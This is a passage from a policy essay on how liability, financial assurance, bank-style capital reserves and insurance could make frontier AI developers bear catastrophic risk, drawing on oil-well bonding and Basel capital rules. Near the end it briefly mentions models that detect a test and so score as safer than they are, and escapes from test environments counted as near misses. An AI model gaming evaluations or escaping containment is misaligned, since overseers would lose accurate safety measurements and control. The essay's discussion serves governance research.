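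The same developer may also run a system that does more harm than good. Suppose the system earns $300 million a year and, without the safeguard, causes $500 million of expected harm. The developer expects to pay only $200 million of that, so it makes a profit while society as a whole loses $200 million a year.

Shavell shows that the problem is milder under negligence, which counts against the strict liability that Weil favours. The safeguard only halves the developer's chance of having to pay under strict liability, but it removes the liability altogether under negligence, provided that courts regard the safeguard as reasonable care. Buying it would reduce the expected liability of a developer with $25 billion by $250 million under negligence, but by only $125 million under strict liability. This advantage disappears if the court has never heard of the safeguard, which could well happen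 with frontier AI.

A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy insurance. If the developer with $20 billion bought $50 billion of cover, three-fifths of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear.

The economist T. Randolph Beard argued in 1990 that a company facing bankruptcy might take too much care instead of too little. If an accident bankrupts the company, any money it spent on safety would otherwise have gone to victims, so the owners in effect get their precautions at a discount. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon replied in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (1997) that sensible owners would pay spare money to themselves as dividends rather than leave it for victims to collect, so each dollar of safety would cost them a full dollar. The discount is also trivial for rare catastrophes. With a 0.5% chance of an accident, it would take about $1 million off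 a $200 million safeguard.

### How companies exploit the limit

Companies can arrange to be judgment-proof. In 1980, 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading with the United States belonged to companies that owned only one ship, according to figures that van ’t Veld and colleagues cite. By 1991 the share was 45.5%. If such a tanker spills its oil, the victims can usually claim only against the company that owned it, and not against any sister company that owns another ship in the fleet. In July 1990, weeks before the Oil Pollution Act became law, a Texas trader was offering to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and to bear the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Shipowners plainly understood the advantage of single-ship companies, though the 1990 Act can't explain the whole rise in their share, which covers 11 years.

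Companies can avoid paying even more easily when the harm takes decades to appear, as with many diseases that workers develop from exposure to toxic materials. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that large companies respond by handing the dangerous work to small ones, which may no longer exist when the workers fall ill. In their study of small firms' entry into American industries between 1967 and 1980, they link the arrival of small corporations in risky sectors to a change in liability rules in the early 1970s.

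That link doesn't show that the small companies took less care. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares American states' rules on hazardous waste. It found that the number of small firms did not necessarily grow when states adopted strict liability, though small firms may have moved into riskier processes. Strict liability still made pollution releases rarer and less severe, so liability can reduce harm even when it is weakened by a limit on what companies can pay.

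*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) provides better evidence about how much care companies take. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company is liable as the operator of an insolvent subsidiary's toxic site only if the parent ran the site itself. Courts in some regions had previously held parents liable if they could control the subsidiary, even if they didn't. Courts elsewhere already used a narrow test, so the ruling changed the law only in some regions.

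Akey and Appel used data on 6,953 parent companies to compare plants in the two groups of regions, including plants with the same parent. Where parents gained protection, toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% over the next five years. Plants made 15% to 17% fewer production changes to prevent pollution, while their output stayed about the same. The extra pollution came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, where the parent's protection matters most, which makes other explanations less likely.

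An AI company could release its riskiest models through a subsidiary with few assets. A liability law for AI would have to specify when the parent must pay.

### Money set aside in advance

Trying to collect money after the harm often fails. The US government claimed $4.8 billion for environmental clean-up from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura, but all three filed for bankruptcy, and Akey and Appel note that the government recovered only a fraction of what it claimed. Financial assurance is meant to solve this problem by requiring a company, before it starts work, to set aside money or obtain a guarantee to pay for possible harm or clean-up. The company can usually deposit cash, get a letter of credit from a bank, or buy a bond from a surety, a firm that promises to pay if the company does not. A surety charges more if the company looks risky and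 may refuse to issue a bond at all.

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Boomhower studied a 2001 Texas law that extended a bond requirement to all oil and gas companies. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when to comply. Boomhower could therefore compare companies that already had a bond with similar ones that did not yet need one.

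The requirement drove out many small companies. Boomhower estimates that it raised the share of companies leaving the industry that year by five to seven percentage points. About 28% of the smallest fifth left, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. Among the smaller four-fifths, a company's output fell by about 5% once it had a bond. Departing companies abandoned 65% fewer wells per site they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that they fell among small drillers, with no meaningful change among large ones. Much of the production moved to larger companies with better records.

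Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% in Texas after June 2001, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. This evidence is weaker because it compares the whole state before and after that date, and something else may have changed in Texas at the same time.

The bonds achieved this although they were small. A company with up to ten wells needs a $25,000 bond, and one with 11 to 99 wells needs a $50,000 bond, according to the law firm Graves Dougherty Hearon & Moody. But a fifth of Texas operators had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year, and a surety would be reluctant to guarantee a year's revenue for a company with a bad record. The bonds probably worked more by screening out the worst companies than by putting enough money at stake to cover the damage.

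The bonds do not cover the damage. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that Texas expected to pay $303 million to clean up 6,000 abandoned wells, or about $50,000 each, so a $25,000 bond for ten wells would pay to clean up half of one. Bonds paid a sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that bonds were too small to plug the average abandoned well in 11 of 13 states. Legislators rarely update the amounts. Texas last revised its bond sizes in 1991, and the federal government set its minimums in the 1950s and 1960s and left them unchanged for decades as prices rose, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2025).

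Companies have also gotten around the requirement by selling their wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, shows that owners tend to sell wells with little revenue to companies with little revenue, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a sale. By April 2026 Texas had over 12,000 abandoned wells without a solvent owner, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch (2026). The state now also directly requires companies to plug wells after 15 years of inactivity. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that enforcement must begin in September 2027.

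The weakest guarantee is a company's own promise. American coal companies must guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, but many states accept a financially strong company's own promise as the guarantee. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these self-guarantees. Wyoming settled for a priority claim of $61 million to back $411 million of Alpha's clean-up costs. Arch and Peabody later replaced their promises with guarantees from other firms, so the public avoided the worst outcome. A self-guarantee is still worth least when the state needs it, and the same would be true if an AI developer met a requirement to cover harm by pointing to its share price.

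Financial assurance for AI would have to be very large. The developer in the invented example would buy the safeguard only if it had at least $40 billion at stake, although its expected harm is only $500 million a year. Shavell objects that a minimum level of assets shuts out companies that could pay for the harm they are expected to do but not for their worst accident. Compulsory insurance requires only a premium, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that it weakens the incentive to take care when insurers can't observe precautions. Legislators would also have to choose the size of the guarantee. They have set bonds too low for plugging wells, which contractors do routinely, and I would not expect them to do better with a catastrophe that has never happened.

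### Which AI developers could pay

Trout asked in 2025 which developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, but small developers such as Mistral and Cohere could not. Trout was unsure about Anthropic and OpenAI, which had few assets to sell and would have had to raise the money from investors.

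Anthropic has since raised $81 billion in the largest initial share offering on record, in November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It could probably pay $20 billion now, but it raised the money to spend, and nothing requires it to set any aside for victims. OpenAI still depends on its investors. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $10 billion.

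*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites two larger losses for comparison: Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

| Could the developer pay? | $20 billion | $125 billion | $16 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Yes | Probably | No |
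| Anthropic | Probably, while its share proceeds last | Only with much more from investors | No |
| OpenAI | Depends on investors | Unlikely | No |
| Small developers | No | No | No |

A company's owners can lose more than its net assets, because bankruptcy would also cost them its future profits. A developer with a high share price therefore has more reason to be careful than its net assets suggest. But victims can't rely on a high share price to fund their compensation, because it would probably collapse after a catastrophe.

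Trout doubts that inability to pay is the main reason developers neglect safety. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This intuition is plausible for accidents of that size, which the largest developers can already afford. It does not apply to a pandemic, for which every developer is judgment-proof.

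### What Character.AI's victims can recover

A small developer can be judgment-proof even for ordinary harm. Character.AI, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, was once worth more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, while facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users. In early December it said a buyer had won its platform at auction for over $32 million, pending court approval.

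Under American law, a bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against the company. Lenders with collateral collect from it first. The lawyers and administrators who handle the bankruptcy are paid next, along with certain wages and taxes. People with injury claims then share whatever is left with the other ordinary creditors. A settlement the company had agreed to but not yet paid would generally be treated the same way. The court can also sell the business free of most old claims, so the new owner can keep running the chatbots without owing the families anything.

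Nobody yet knows what the families will receive. If the sale raised $32 million, $12 million of that went to lenders and costs, and ordinary claims came to $200 million, each claimant would get 10 cents on the dollar. The families may receive more if the company had liability insurance, or if they can collect from another defendant, such as Google in Garcia's case.

Much of Character.AI's value had left the company before the lawsuits were filed. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google hired its founders and reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed its technology and bought out its investors. The deal had ordinary commercial reasons, but van 't Veld and colleagues would expect the same result from owners trying to avoid liability, and the result is no better for victims when the motive is commercial.

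### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman proposes "shared residual liability": when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurers, which jointly cover the policyholders of an insurer that fails. Each AI developer's share would depend on its own riskiness, estimated from factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

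The main attraction is that rivals would have a reason to watch each other. In the invented example, the developer can pay $20 billion of the $50 billion, so its rivals would owe $30 billion. The safeguard would save the developer $100 million a year and its rivals $150 million between them. Neither saving alone covers the $200 million cost, but together they do. If the rivals contributed $120 million and the developer paid the other $80 million, everyone would gain.

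Friedman expects developers to make such bargains. They might agree on common safety practices and outside audits, share tools for controlling AI models, or form a mutual, an insurance company that its policyholders own. Many of the largest American law firms already insure themselves this way. Since agreements among competitors can break antitrust law, he would explicitly exempt these.

However, each rival would prefer the others to pay for the safeguard, and none can easily see what risks the developer is taking. There is some evidence that people monitor a company when its failures will cost them money. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) examined a 2008 ruling that made it harder for companies to escape certain clean-up duties through bankruptcy, which left less money for their lenders. Companies close to bankruptcy then emitted less of the pollutants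 the ruling covered. But a lender can charge more interest or attach conditions to a loan, whereas OpenAI has no similar power over Google. Shared liability would work better if the law also gave developers a right to inspect each other, perhaps through the mutual.

Making rivals pay creates little moral hazard if they pay only after the responsible developer has spent everything it has. That developer could still lose $20 billion, as it could today, so it has little reason to take less care. But Friedman also considers making the rivals pay sooner to save a company that is, for example, close to a major safety breakthrough. If they paid everything above $10 billion, the safeguard would save the developer only $50 million a year. He suggests treating the payments as loans to restore the incentive. Refusing the exception would be simpler, because any failing developer could claim to be close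 to a breakthrough.

The formula for dividing the bill is a more serious weakness, because it uses computing power, model size and revenue, which measure how big a developer is rather than how careful it is. A developer that bought the safeguard would still owe the same share of the bill for a rival's catastrophe. One that found a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power would owe less.

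Shared liability also applies only after a court holds someone liable, as Friedman concedes. Even then, the whole industry could not pay $16 trillion, and a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt one developer might also make the others' share prices collapse.

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would authorise joint and several liability across the companies involved in building and supplying an AI product. Victims could then collect from the richest of those companies.

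Shavell's analysis suggests that holding cloud providers liable has an advantage over charging a developer's rivals. Extending liability reduces risk if the additional party has assets to lose and can control the party causing the danger. Unlike a competitor, a cloud provider can cut off a careless developer's computing power. But evidence from medicine counts against extending liability, since obstetric care improved after states limited joint and several liability.

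For harm beyond what any group of companies could pay, Shavell's remaining remedies are direct regulation and criminal penalties. Neither depends entirely on the company's wealth, because a regulator can stop a release and a court can imprison an executive whose company has no assets left.

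## Capital requirements, from banks to AI developers

Like an AI developer, a bank can cause losses much larger than its owners' stake. Most of the money it lends belongs to depositors. If enough borrowers default, the owners lose what they put in, and the depositors or the government's deposit insurance fund loses the rest. Governments therefore impose capital requirements, which make a bank raise part of its funding from its owners.

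### A small bank's balance sheet

A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and owes its depositors $94 million, which leaves $6 million of capital. Regulators multiply each asset by a risk weight, which is higher for assets that are more likely to lose value. With American risk weights, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), the calculation looks like this:

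| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government bonds | $20 million | 0% | $0 |
| Home mortgages | $40 million | 50% | $20 million |
| Business loans | $40 million | 100% | $40 million |
| Total | $100 million | | $60 million |

The bank's capital ratio is $6 million divided by $60 million, or 10%. The minimum is 8%.

If $2 million of the business loans go bad, the bank's capital falls to $4 million and its ratio to 6.9%. Depositors lose nothing, because the bank still has $98 million to cover the $94 million it owes them. But the bank is now in breach of its capital requirement, so it can't pay dividends, faces limits on growth, and has 45 days to give regulators a plan for restoring its capital. If its capital fell to 2% of its total assets, regulators would normally take it over.

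The bank can return to 8% by raising about $640,000 from its owners. It can instead replace $8 million of business loans with government bonds, which cuts its risk-weighted assets to $50 million without adding capital.

This bank has lent out its owners' $6 million along with the deposits, so "holding" capital doesn't mean keeping it in a vault. Capital differs from a Texas driller's bond, which guarantees money for a particular purpose, and from insurance, which brings in someone else's money. It is the company's own money and absorbs any loss the company makes, so accident victims have no special claim on it.

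A bank-style ratio would hardly constrain an AI developer that gets most of its money from shareholders. Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors in a single round in May 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). A developer that raised all its money this way and spent it on data centres would have a far higher capital ratio than any bank, but it might have no cash to compensate victims. A useful capital rule for AI would have to specify which assets the developer must hold, such as cash or government bonds. It would also have to put victims ahead of lenders, who could otherwise take the reserve in a bankruptcy.

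### How banks lowered their requirements

International rules on bank capital come from the Basel Committee, a group of regulators. Its first agreement, in 1988, put assets into a few broad categories. Banks needed as much capital for a loan to a risky company as for a loan to a sound one, so they had a reason to prefer the risky company, which paid more interest.

Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks estimate each borrower's chance of default with their own models. A lower estimate meant a lower risk weight. Regulators had to approve each model, and a bank had to have used it internally for at least three years.

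In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), Behn, Haselmann and Vig checked these estimates against German loan records from 2008 to 2012. Banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, so a company could have a loan from one bank whose estimate affected that bank's capital and a loan from another bank whose estimate did not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower.

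The loans were no safer, and in every year of the study more of them defaulted than the banks had predicted. Predictions that didn't affect capital were about right or slightly too high. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they had understated, which suggests they knew about the risk. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%. Banks that were short of capital understated the risk most.

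Behn and colleagues found that banks' risk estimates for loans made in the year after the reform turned out to be more optimistic than those for loans made in the year before. The banks didn't cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system, and the paper doesn't accuse them of fraud. When lower estimates save a bank money, its estimates can become more optimistic without anyone deciding to lie.

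This should have been easy for regulators to catch. The study covers about 66,000 lending relationships in 2008, and roughly 2% to 3% of the loans defaulted each year, which gave regulators well over a thousand defaults a year to compare with the predictions. Banks also had to revise any model that did not match actual defaults, yet the gap was still there in 2012.

The new system also favoured large banks. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study adopted it, because the models were expensive to build. Behn and colleagues estimate that these banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. If only the largest AI developers could afford an approved risk model, they would gain a similar advantage over smaller rivals.

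A bank can also raise its capital ratio by doing less business. In 2011 the European Banking Authority ordered some banks to reach a 9% ratio by June 2012. It chose the largest banks in each country until they made up half of that country's banking sector, so some banks it left out in large countries were as big as banks it chose in small ones. *Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Mosk, 2018) describes a study by Mosk, Reint Gropp and others that compared the chosen banks with similar banks that were left out. Both groups increased their capital by 19%, but the chosen banks raised their ratios by 1.9 percentage points more by shrinking their risk-weighted assets.

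The chosen banks lent less to companies and households. Investment at companies that depended on them grew 6 percentage points less than at other companies, and sales grew 5 points less. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues found in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* that some of the new capital existed only in the official figures, which the banks inflated by changing what they subtracted, without a matching increase in the equity on their books.

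Mosk suggests that regulators should require banks to raise a fixed amount of new capital, as the United States did in 2009, instead of meeting a ratio. For AI, a ratio might be better, because a developer could meet it by training fewer dangerous models. That would reduce the activity itself, which most safety rules do not limit. But this would help only if the risk weights were roughly right. If they were wrong, the developer would cut back on whatever the regulator had mistakenly marked as dangerous.

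The best evidence in favour of capital rules comes from Spain, which in 2000 began requiring banks to set money aside for loan losses that had not yet happened. Banks built up these buffers in good years and could draw on them in bad ones. The rules affected some banks more than others, and *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers, and credit supply* (Jimenez, Ongena and colleagues, 2017) compares the companies that borrowed from them. In bad times, each extra percentage point of buffer increased credit to companies by 9 percentage points, their employment by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point.

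Some lending shifted to banks that the rules affected less or not at all. The buffers were also much too small for the crash in Spanish property, and Spain had to borrow about €41 billion from other euro countries to rescue its banks. Still, the banks had the buffers when they needed them because the government had made them save during a boom. AI developers would also find it far easier to build a reserve while investors are enthusiastic than after an accident.

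### Leverage limits and other repairs

Risk weights can fail even when banks do not manipulate them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks bought highly rated mortgage-backed securities, partly because these paid more than other assets with the same risk weight. The securities then lost far more than expected.

To guard against such mistakes, regulators also impose a leverage limit, which sets a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, regardless of risk. Under the American risk weights, a bank needs no capital for $100 million of government bonds and $12 million for $100 million of long-overdue loans. Under a 4% leverage limit, it needs $4 million for either. The limit protects against losses on assets that everyone wrongly believes are safe. But if it were the only rule, banks would have a reason to swap safe assets for risky ones.

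Miller (2024), in *ChatGPT 4.0 on Simple, Higher Regulatory Capital Requirements*, would accept that drawback and rely on a much higher leverage limit, such as 15%. At that level, the small bank above would need $15 million of capital instead of $6 million, which would leave more room for error about any single asset. Miller estimates that capital rules make up at least a fifth of the words in two American regulators' rulebooks.

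The Basel Committee instead restricted banks' use of their own models. Under its latest rules, a bank that uses its own models must count risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. American regulators want to go further and drop banks' models for credit risk, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026).

These repairs took a long time. The committee proposed Basel II in June 1999 and released it in June 2004, according to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. Germany applied it in 2007. American regulators began applying its successor, Basel III, in 2013, and the committee agreed on the last part in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2023). The United States had still not adopted that part on December 1, when Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman* that the Federal Reserve expected to vote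 on it by the end of the year.

Meanwhile, American requirements are getting looser. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) estimates that rules proposed or adopted since 2025 would together cut required capital by 5.6% to 7.9%, depending on the type of bank. Regulators say in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) that banks would still have substantially more capital than before the 2008 crisis.

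The Federal Reserve has also changed its stress test, which estimates how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession to help set its capital requirement. It will now invite comments on the test's scenarios and models every year and average the results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Banks will understand their requirements better but also find it easier to prepare for the particular recession in the test. An AI regulator that published its safety tests in advance would face the same trade-off.

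### A reserve of money for AI developers

In the invented example, a $200 million safeguard halves the 1% annual chance of a $50 billion accident. Without the safeguard, the developer's expected annual harm is $500 million. If a regulator required a reserve of ten times that amount, the developer would have to keep $5 billion.

If investors want a return of 14% and the reserve earns 4% in government bonds, each dollar held in reserve costs the developer 10 cents a year. The $5 billion reserve therefore costs $500 million a year, which equals the expected harm. Buying the safeguard lowers the required reserve by $2.5 billion and saves $250 million a year, so the developer buys it.

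The reserve would cover only a tenth of the accident's cost, but it would still give the developer enough reason to prevent the accident. Under liability alone, the developer would need to have at least $40 billion at stake for the safeguard to be worth its cost. A reserve can be much smaller because the developer bears its cost every year, whether or not an accident happens.

This works only if the reserve is expensive enough to hold. Investors may accept a lower return from a company with $5 billion in government bonds because its shares are less risky, which would make the reserve less expensive. The developer breaks even on the safeguard if each reserved dollar costs 8 cents. At 5 cents, the safeguard would save only $125 million, and the developer would not buy it.

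The developer could also save the $250 million by leaving the system as it is and reporting that the chance of an accident is 0.5%. The required reserve would fall by the same $2.5 billion, and the developer would keep the $200 million that the safeguard would have cost. If the developer understated its risk by a quarter, about as much as the German banks did, it would save $125 million a year.

Nobody could prove the report wrong. A system with a 1% annual chance of catastrophe has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and halving the annual risk to 0.5% only raises that to about 95%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be almost no help in telling which figure was right.

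A floor like Basel's would limit the exaggeration. If the regulator's standard method required $5 billion, the developer's own estimate could reduce the reserve only to $3.625 billion, saving at most $137.5 million a year. But the floor would also apply to an honest developer, for whom the safeguard would no longer be worth $200 million unless the standard method gave credit for it.

A former bank trader has proposed that AI developers hold a share of each model's revenue in reserve. The share would rise with the risk of misalignment, which is the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The illustrative rates are 1% to 3% for narrow systems whose outputs are mostly provable, 5% to 10% for general models that have passed outside testing, and 20% to 35% or more for autonomous models whose reasoning nobody can verify. A developer earning $20 billion a year from models in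 the riskiest category would reserve at least $4 billion. Moving those models to the middle category, at 10%, would halve the reserve and save the developer $200 million a year.

Revenue is easy to audit but a poor measure of danger. A model that a developer uses only for its own research earns nothing from customers, so it would need no reserve. Yet Amodei aims his waiting period at exactly this use. The reserve proposal would need a separate charge for internal models.

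A more basic objection is that capital protects a bank from financial losses, while the worst AI accidents, such as one that caused a pandemic, would kill people, which no reserve could make good. A reserve requirement is therefore useful mainly for making riskier development more expensive, and how well it does this depends on how accurately the risk is estimated.

### Buffers of testing instead of money

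*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows the structure of the Basel rules but requires safety work instead of capital. It starts with models that developers use internally, because these are often the most capable and the least regulated. Models scored as more dangerous would need more testing, more independent audits, tighter isolation from networks or slower deployment.

The main score estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

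Compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for how effectively the developer used it. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. A model trained with the equivalent of 10^26 operations, with an A of 0.5 and an R of 0.1, would score 5 × 10^24.

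The second measure is how many hours experts have spent red-teaming the model, which means trying to make it misbehave. Hours count for more if the testers are independent and have good access to the model. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by a fully independent tester who can only send the model prompts would count as 200, while the same hours with full access to its internals would count as 1,000. Finally, a robustness score measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it unfamiliar tasks.

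Unlike a money reserve, these buffers reduce the danger directly, through testing and isolation. But they leave the developer little choice of precautions and provide no compensation for harm. The scheme is closer to direct regulation that gets stricter as the score rises than to a price on risk.

The formula measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leaders, so a developer's score can fall when a rival releases a more autonomous system, even though the developer's own model is as dangerous as before. Mehta considers this moving scale a strength because it keeps up with the industry, but a regulator would have to raise the requirements each time the leader advanced.

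Another problem with multiplication is that a powerful model in a sealed test environment would score close to zero, because it has almost no reach. Mehta would set a minimum value for reach to prevent this. The Hugging Face attack shows that the minimum should not be small.

Mehta considers gaming the most serious weakness of his proposal. He would give evaluators standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publish the developer's own score beside the standard one, and let outside auditors check both. These are sensible ideas from Basel, but they don't protect the other two measures from gaming. A developer could buy thousands of hours of repetitive testing, although Mehta would discount these, and a model that detects a test could get a robustness score that is too high.

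Mehta would also tighten the buffers when AI progress speeds up and relax them when it slows, much as regulators vary banks' buffers over the business cycle. The Spanish study offers little support for this, because Spain's buffers helped by letting banks keep lending in a recession, when the economy needed credit. There is no equivalent moment when society would need developers to take more risk with AI.

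### Risk weights without a loss history

German banks had to start with models for which they had enough data on past loans. No model of AI catastrophe could meet that standard, so a regulator would have to base capital requirements on something other than past losses.

Training compute is the easiest candidate to measure. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that regulators already use it as a stand-in for danger, as in the EU's AI Act and a former US executive order. Like total assets in a leverage limit, compute is hard to fake but doesn't reflect precautions. The $200 million safeguard would not change the developer's training compute, so a reserve based on compute alone would give the developer no reason to buy it.

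Dangerous capabilities are a better guide. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined capability levels that trigger stronger protections, such as tighter security. A regulator could attach a risk weight to each level. But developers wrote these definitions themselves, and if they also ran the tests, they would be in the same position as the German banks. Outside testers would have to decide which level a model had reached.

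Near misses are AI's closest equivalent to loan defaults. A regulator could count escapes from test environments, thefts of models and blocked attempts at misuse, which happen often enough to reveal a trend. But nobody knows how many near misses correspond to one catastrophe, and a developer could lower its count by looking less carefully. To discourage this, the regulator could raise the reserve sharply for incidents that outsiders discover and only slightly, if at all, for those the developer reports promptly.

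Experience with bank capital rules supports using a few broad risk categories, with weights that the regulator sets and the developer can't adjust. Independent capability tests would determine the category, and training compute would set a minimum reserve. Developers would get fixed discounts for safeguards that an inspector can verify, much as a bank needs less capital for a loan with good collateral. A developer couldn't save money by underestimating its own risk, but in the example, a 50% discount for the safeguard would save it $250 million a year.

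Officials would then have to know which safeguards work and how well, and the main reason to prefer a charge over a rule was that they don't know this. A developer that invented a better safeguard would get no discount until the regulator added it to the list. If that took as long as the Basel revisions, the developer would have replaced the model many times before getting the discount.

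## Insurance for AI developers

An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has a stronger reason than a regulator to find out which of a client's safeguards work. Weil notes that insurers built the inspection systems for boilers and have long required airworthy planes and qualified pilots as a condition of aviation cover. Car insurers fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. These ratings are an encouraging precedent for AI because they protect people who didn't choose the car, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would not have chosen the model.

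### How cover can make a client safer or more careless

Suppose a bakery buys fire insurance. A risk-based premium would fall if the bakery installed sprinklers, and a deductible would make it pay the first $10,000 of any damage. The insurer could also inspect the ovens, require a working alarm, refuse to cover a bakery with bad wiring, or reject a claim if the baker had switched the alarm off. Trout lists these tools and adds that insurers sometimes research safer methods, coach their clients or lobby for stricter laws.

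Insurers have a profit motive to reduce their customers' risk, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Lower risk lets an insurer offer cheaper policies and win customers. Once it has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid out for an accident that was avoided. Car insurers therefore offer safety training and devices that monitor driving.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, since a company has less reason to prevent accidents if its insurer pays for them. Trout's test compares how careful a company would be with and without insurance. Insurance has a "net regulatory effect" if the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the carelessness that insurance causes. The possible gain depends on how careless the company was to begin with, since insurance can't improve the precautions of a company that already takes the right ones.

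Trout expects the largest gains from insuring catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, because market pressure to prevent them is weak and people judge such risks badly. His employer insures AI but did not fund his research.

### The safeguard with and without insurance

In the invented example, a $200 million safeguard halves the 1% annual chance of a $50 billion accident, but saves a developer with $20 billion of assets only $100 million a year. If an insurer covers the first $20 billion of damage and charges a premium equal to the claims it expects, the premium is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million a year. The safeguard cuts that premium to $100 million. It also still saves the developer the original $100 million, because the damage exceeds the cover by $30 billion and an accident would still wipe out the developer's assets. The total saving is $200 million, which equals what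 the safeguard costs.

If the insurer charged the same premium regardless of what the developer did, the saving would stay at $100 million. Even this badly priced insurance would create no moral hazard, because the accident would ruin the owners with or without it.

Insurance creates moral hazard when the developer could have paid for the accident without it. If the damage were $15 billion, the safeguard would save an uninsured developer $75 million a year, but a fully insured developer with a flat premium would save nothing. With a $10 billion deductible, the insured developer would save $50 million a year. An insurance requirement for AI should therefore leave developers to pay for most of the harm they can afford and mainly cover the harm they can't.

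Because the developer is judgment-proof, it has no financial reason to buy the $20 billion policy voluntarily. Weil concludes that the market is unlikely to insure the largest catastrophes unless the law requires coverage.

The insurer also has to be able to judge how well the safeguard works. If it couldn't, and offered a 25% discount instead of 50%, the developer would save $150 million in total and would not buy the safeguard.

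### The AI insurance market in 2026

Insurers have been moving to exclude AI claims from the standard liability policies they sell to businesses. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have each asked US state regulators for permission to do so, according to *The coverage gap*. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even if AI is only a small part of a product. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

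Insurers fear that many claims will arrive at once. A company that insures houses in many cities can pay for a fire in one house with premiums from the other houses. But if thousands of an insurer's clients use the same AI model, one flaw could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

Most insurance policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. A business may discover only after an accident that its insurer disagrees about what the policy covers.

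Some insurers are expanding their cover for AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, according to Weil, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors. Cyber insurers have extended their cover to security failures caused by AI and to fraud that uses faked voices or videos. These policies cover frequent, fairly small losses, which are the easiest to price.

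Developers have had trouble finding much larger cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, and that one source thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for less than 1% of the $50 billion accident.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants the government to help the market grow. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to make insurance speed up the adoption of AI. The harm from wider adoption could outweigh any gain in safety. For example, if better insurance made each use of AI 10% safer but doubled businesses' use of it, total harm would rise by 80%.

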